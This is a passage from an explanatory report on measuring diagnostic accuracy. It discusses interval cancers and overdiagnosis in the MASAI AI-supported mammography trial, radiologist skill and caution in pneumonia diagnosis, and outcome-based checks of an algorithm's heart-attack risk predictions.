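Cancers that were invisible at screening make the ratio look closer to 1. Lund University gives the counts as 82 and 93, a difference of 11. If 41% of the 93 were invisible at screening, as in the Norwegian review, only about 55 were potentially detectable, and a drop of 11 would be a reduction of about 20% in those cancers. This is only an illustration, since the Norwegian program used a different kind of mammogram and the difference of 11 is uncertain.

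The trial's sensitivity figures are harder to interpret. Together with the interval cancers, they imply the following numbers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Reported sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group has 65 more known cancers, although randomization should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Chance could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so the extra detections did not come with a higher false-alarm rate. The gap most likely arose because AI-supported screening found slow-growing cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Similar cancers in the other group remained undiscovered, so they did not count as misses.

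The reported sensitivity without AI is therefore probably too high. If that group also had 420 cancers, screening found only 62% of them, and AI's advantage was 18 percentage points instead of 7. But some of the 65 extra cancers might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers, called overdiagnosis, raises measured sensitivity and exposes women to unnecessary treatment. If all 65 were harmless, AI's benefit would be limited to the 11 fewer interval cancers.

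One expert commenting on the trial's first results for the Science Media Centre wanted to see the grades and biological subtypes of the detected cancers, because a similar distribution in both groups would ease fears of overdiagnosis. Lund University reports that the additional cancers were mostly small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but does not rule out overdiagnosis, since some small invasive cancers also grow slowly. Later screening rounds could provide better evidence, because if AI mainly found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group in the next round.

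The interval cancers in the AI group also seemed less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

MASAI compares two ways of running a screening program, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the AI alone. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) points out that the trial tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country. The trial also doesn't show whether AI-supported mammography improves survival, and *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that there is no direct evidence yet that it does.

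A larger trial could narrow the uncertainty about interval cancers. England launched one in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. If researchers split the women evenly and found the same interval cancer rates as in MASAI, the confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.78 to 0.99.

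### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Random assignment can also show which radiologists are more accurate, and hospitals sometimes assign cases randomly without planning to. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied pneumonia in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system, using about 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read between 1999 and 2015.

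One pneumonia study counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. Pneumonia suits this approach because untreated patients eventually develop clear symptoms, as SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses* explains. But follow-up can't identify false alarms, because most diagnosed patients receive antibiotics, and once they recover it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

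The X-rays usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so within the same hospital and at similar times, every radiologist should have received a similar mix of patients. This makes it possible to separate skill from caution. Suppose radiologists A and B each read 1,000 X-rays. A diagnoses pneumonia in 90 patients and misses 8 cases, while B diagnoses it in 120 and misses 14. If each group contains S patients with pneumonia, then

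A's correct diagnoses = S − 8, and A's false alarms = 90 − (S − 8) = 98 − S

B's correct diagnoses = S − 14, and B's false alarms = 120 − (S − 14) = 134 − S.

B found 6 fewer real cases than A and raised 36 more false alarms, whatever the value of S. Greater caution can't explain this, because if B had A's skill and a lower threshold, each extra diagnosis would either catch a case that A missed or add a false alarm, so B would miss no more cases than A. If B had diagnosed more patients and missed fewer cases, either greater skill or greater caution could usually explain the figures.

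Chan and colleagues found that the veterans' radiologists resembled A and B in that those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it. After adjustment, diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th, and misses ranged from 0.2% to 1.8% of patients. In their model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in misses. They estimate that radiologists consider a miss almost seven times as bad as a false alarm, which would lead the less skilled ones to diagnose more patients to be safe.

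The same approach would correct one of the misleading rankings from the section on AI flags, in which a less accurate colleague ranked slightly ahead of the usual radiologist. With 100,000 scans each, the colleague would report 17,900 clots and miss 1,100, while the usual radiologist would report 9,900 and miss 1,000. If follow-up found the same share of each reader's misses, the usual radiologist would rank first.

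The conclusion depends on whether patients were assigned to radiologists close to randomly. Chan and colleagues checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia but did little to predict whether the assigned radiologist diagnosed it often or rarely. There were small imbalances across all 104 hospital groups. In the 44 groups where patients' ages were evenly distributed among radiologists, other characteristics were balanced too, and the link between diagnosing more and missing more was stronger.

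The researchers could also detect a missed pneumonia only if the patient returned to a veterans' hospital and got the right diagnosis there, and some patients will have gone elsewhere. The main results held when the researchers restricted the data to patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system, and when they counted only misses that led to a hospital admission.

Most of the later diagnoses were probably not misses, because the patients had no visible pneumonia at the first visit. The model estimates that 2.6% of at-risk patients without visible pneumonia at that visit developed it and were diagnosed within the window, which is higher than even the 90th-percentile miss rate of 1.8%. As in MASAI, random assignment spreads these new cases about evenly, so they should have little effect on the ranking.

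Absolute sensitivity remains uncertain. Without the full model, the data show only that between 1.5% and 7.3% of patients had pneumonia. A radiologist who missed pneumonia in 1% of all patients would therefore have a sensitivity of 33% if the prevalence were 1.5%, and 86% if it were 7.3%. The model's prevalence estimate of 5.1% gives a sensitivity of 80%.

### Checking an algorithm's picks against outcomes

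Later outcomes can also test whether an algorithm or a doctor was right. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used them to study heart attacks, asking whether emergency doctors test the right patients for blocked heart arteries. Their algorithm analyzes medical records instead of images, but it raises the same problem as a clot detector whose flags radiologists reject.

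Obermeyer and Mullainathan used 246,265 emergency visits and trained an algorithm to predict the result of the definitive test, not the doctor's opinion. Their slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, report that among tested patients, 1.6% of the lowest-risk group had a positive result, compared with 52% of the highest-risk group. Yet doctors had not tested 45% of the highest-risk patients.

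An evaluator who took the algorithm's predictions as the truth would count every untested high-risk patient as a miss. This would be wrong, because only 52% of the tested patients in that group had a positive result. The untested patients may have been healthier than the tested ones, because doctors had information that was not available to the algorithm. Obermeyer and Mullainathan instead used the algorithm only to choose which patients to study, and then looked at what happened to them.

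Within 30 days, 15.6% of the high-risk untested patients had a serious heart problem or died, far above the 2% that the researchers cite as the clinical threshold. This figure excludes very frail patients and those whom doctors diagnosed with a heart problem during the visit. It only approximates the miss rate, because some patients may have had a blocked artery that caused no trouble within a month, while others may have become ill for a new reason.

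Evaluators could follow up patients with rejected clot flags in the same way. With the three-month rates used above, a clot would appear in about 20% of these patients in the independent-errors example and 9% in the shared-errors example, compared with 0.3% and 0.7% of double-negative patients. Such a gap would show that some rejected flags were right, without evaluators having to assume that all of them were. Unlike the second scans described earlier, the comparison would include every patient, but evaluators would still need to allow for doctors watching some patients more closely than others.

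Obermeyer and Mullainathan raise the main objection to their own study. The algorithm had no access to the physical examination or anything else doctors learned after the initial assessment. Doctors might also have recognized that a patient was at high risk but decided that the patient was unlikely to benefit from treatment.

To address this, the researchers looked at high-risk patients who did not get an electrocardiogram and those who did not get a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. Both tests are cheap and routine, so skipping one suggests that the doctor did not suspect a heart attack. Serious heart problems or death followed in 4.9% of patients without an electrocardiogram and 6.6% of those without a troponin test. These rates are above 2% but much lower than 15.6%. Doctors therefore seem to have recognized many of the most dangerous cases, even if they did not order the definitive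 test.

A bad outcome also doesn't prove that testing would have prevented it. To check whether testing helped, the researchers compared patients who happened to arrive during shifts when staff tested many people with those who arrived when staff tested few. Overall death rates were the same, but among the 1 to 2% of patients at highest risk, deaths over the next year were 32% lower for those who arrived during high-testing shifts.

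This comparison assumes that the shifts differed only in how much testing staff did. Staff on high-testing shifts might also have given better care in other ways, but then other patients should probably have benefited too. The result comes from a small share of patients, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Following untested patients is a major advantage over having results only for tested ones. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, which analyzes CT scans for pulmonary embolism, had to assume that each doctor orders a scan whenever a patient's risk exceeds that doctor's threshold. The heart attack results suggest that this assumption can be wrong. Doctors tested many low-risk patients while leaving high-risk ones untested, and those who tested less cut back on useful tests as well as wasteful ones.
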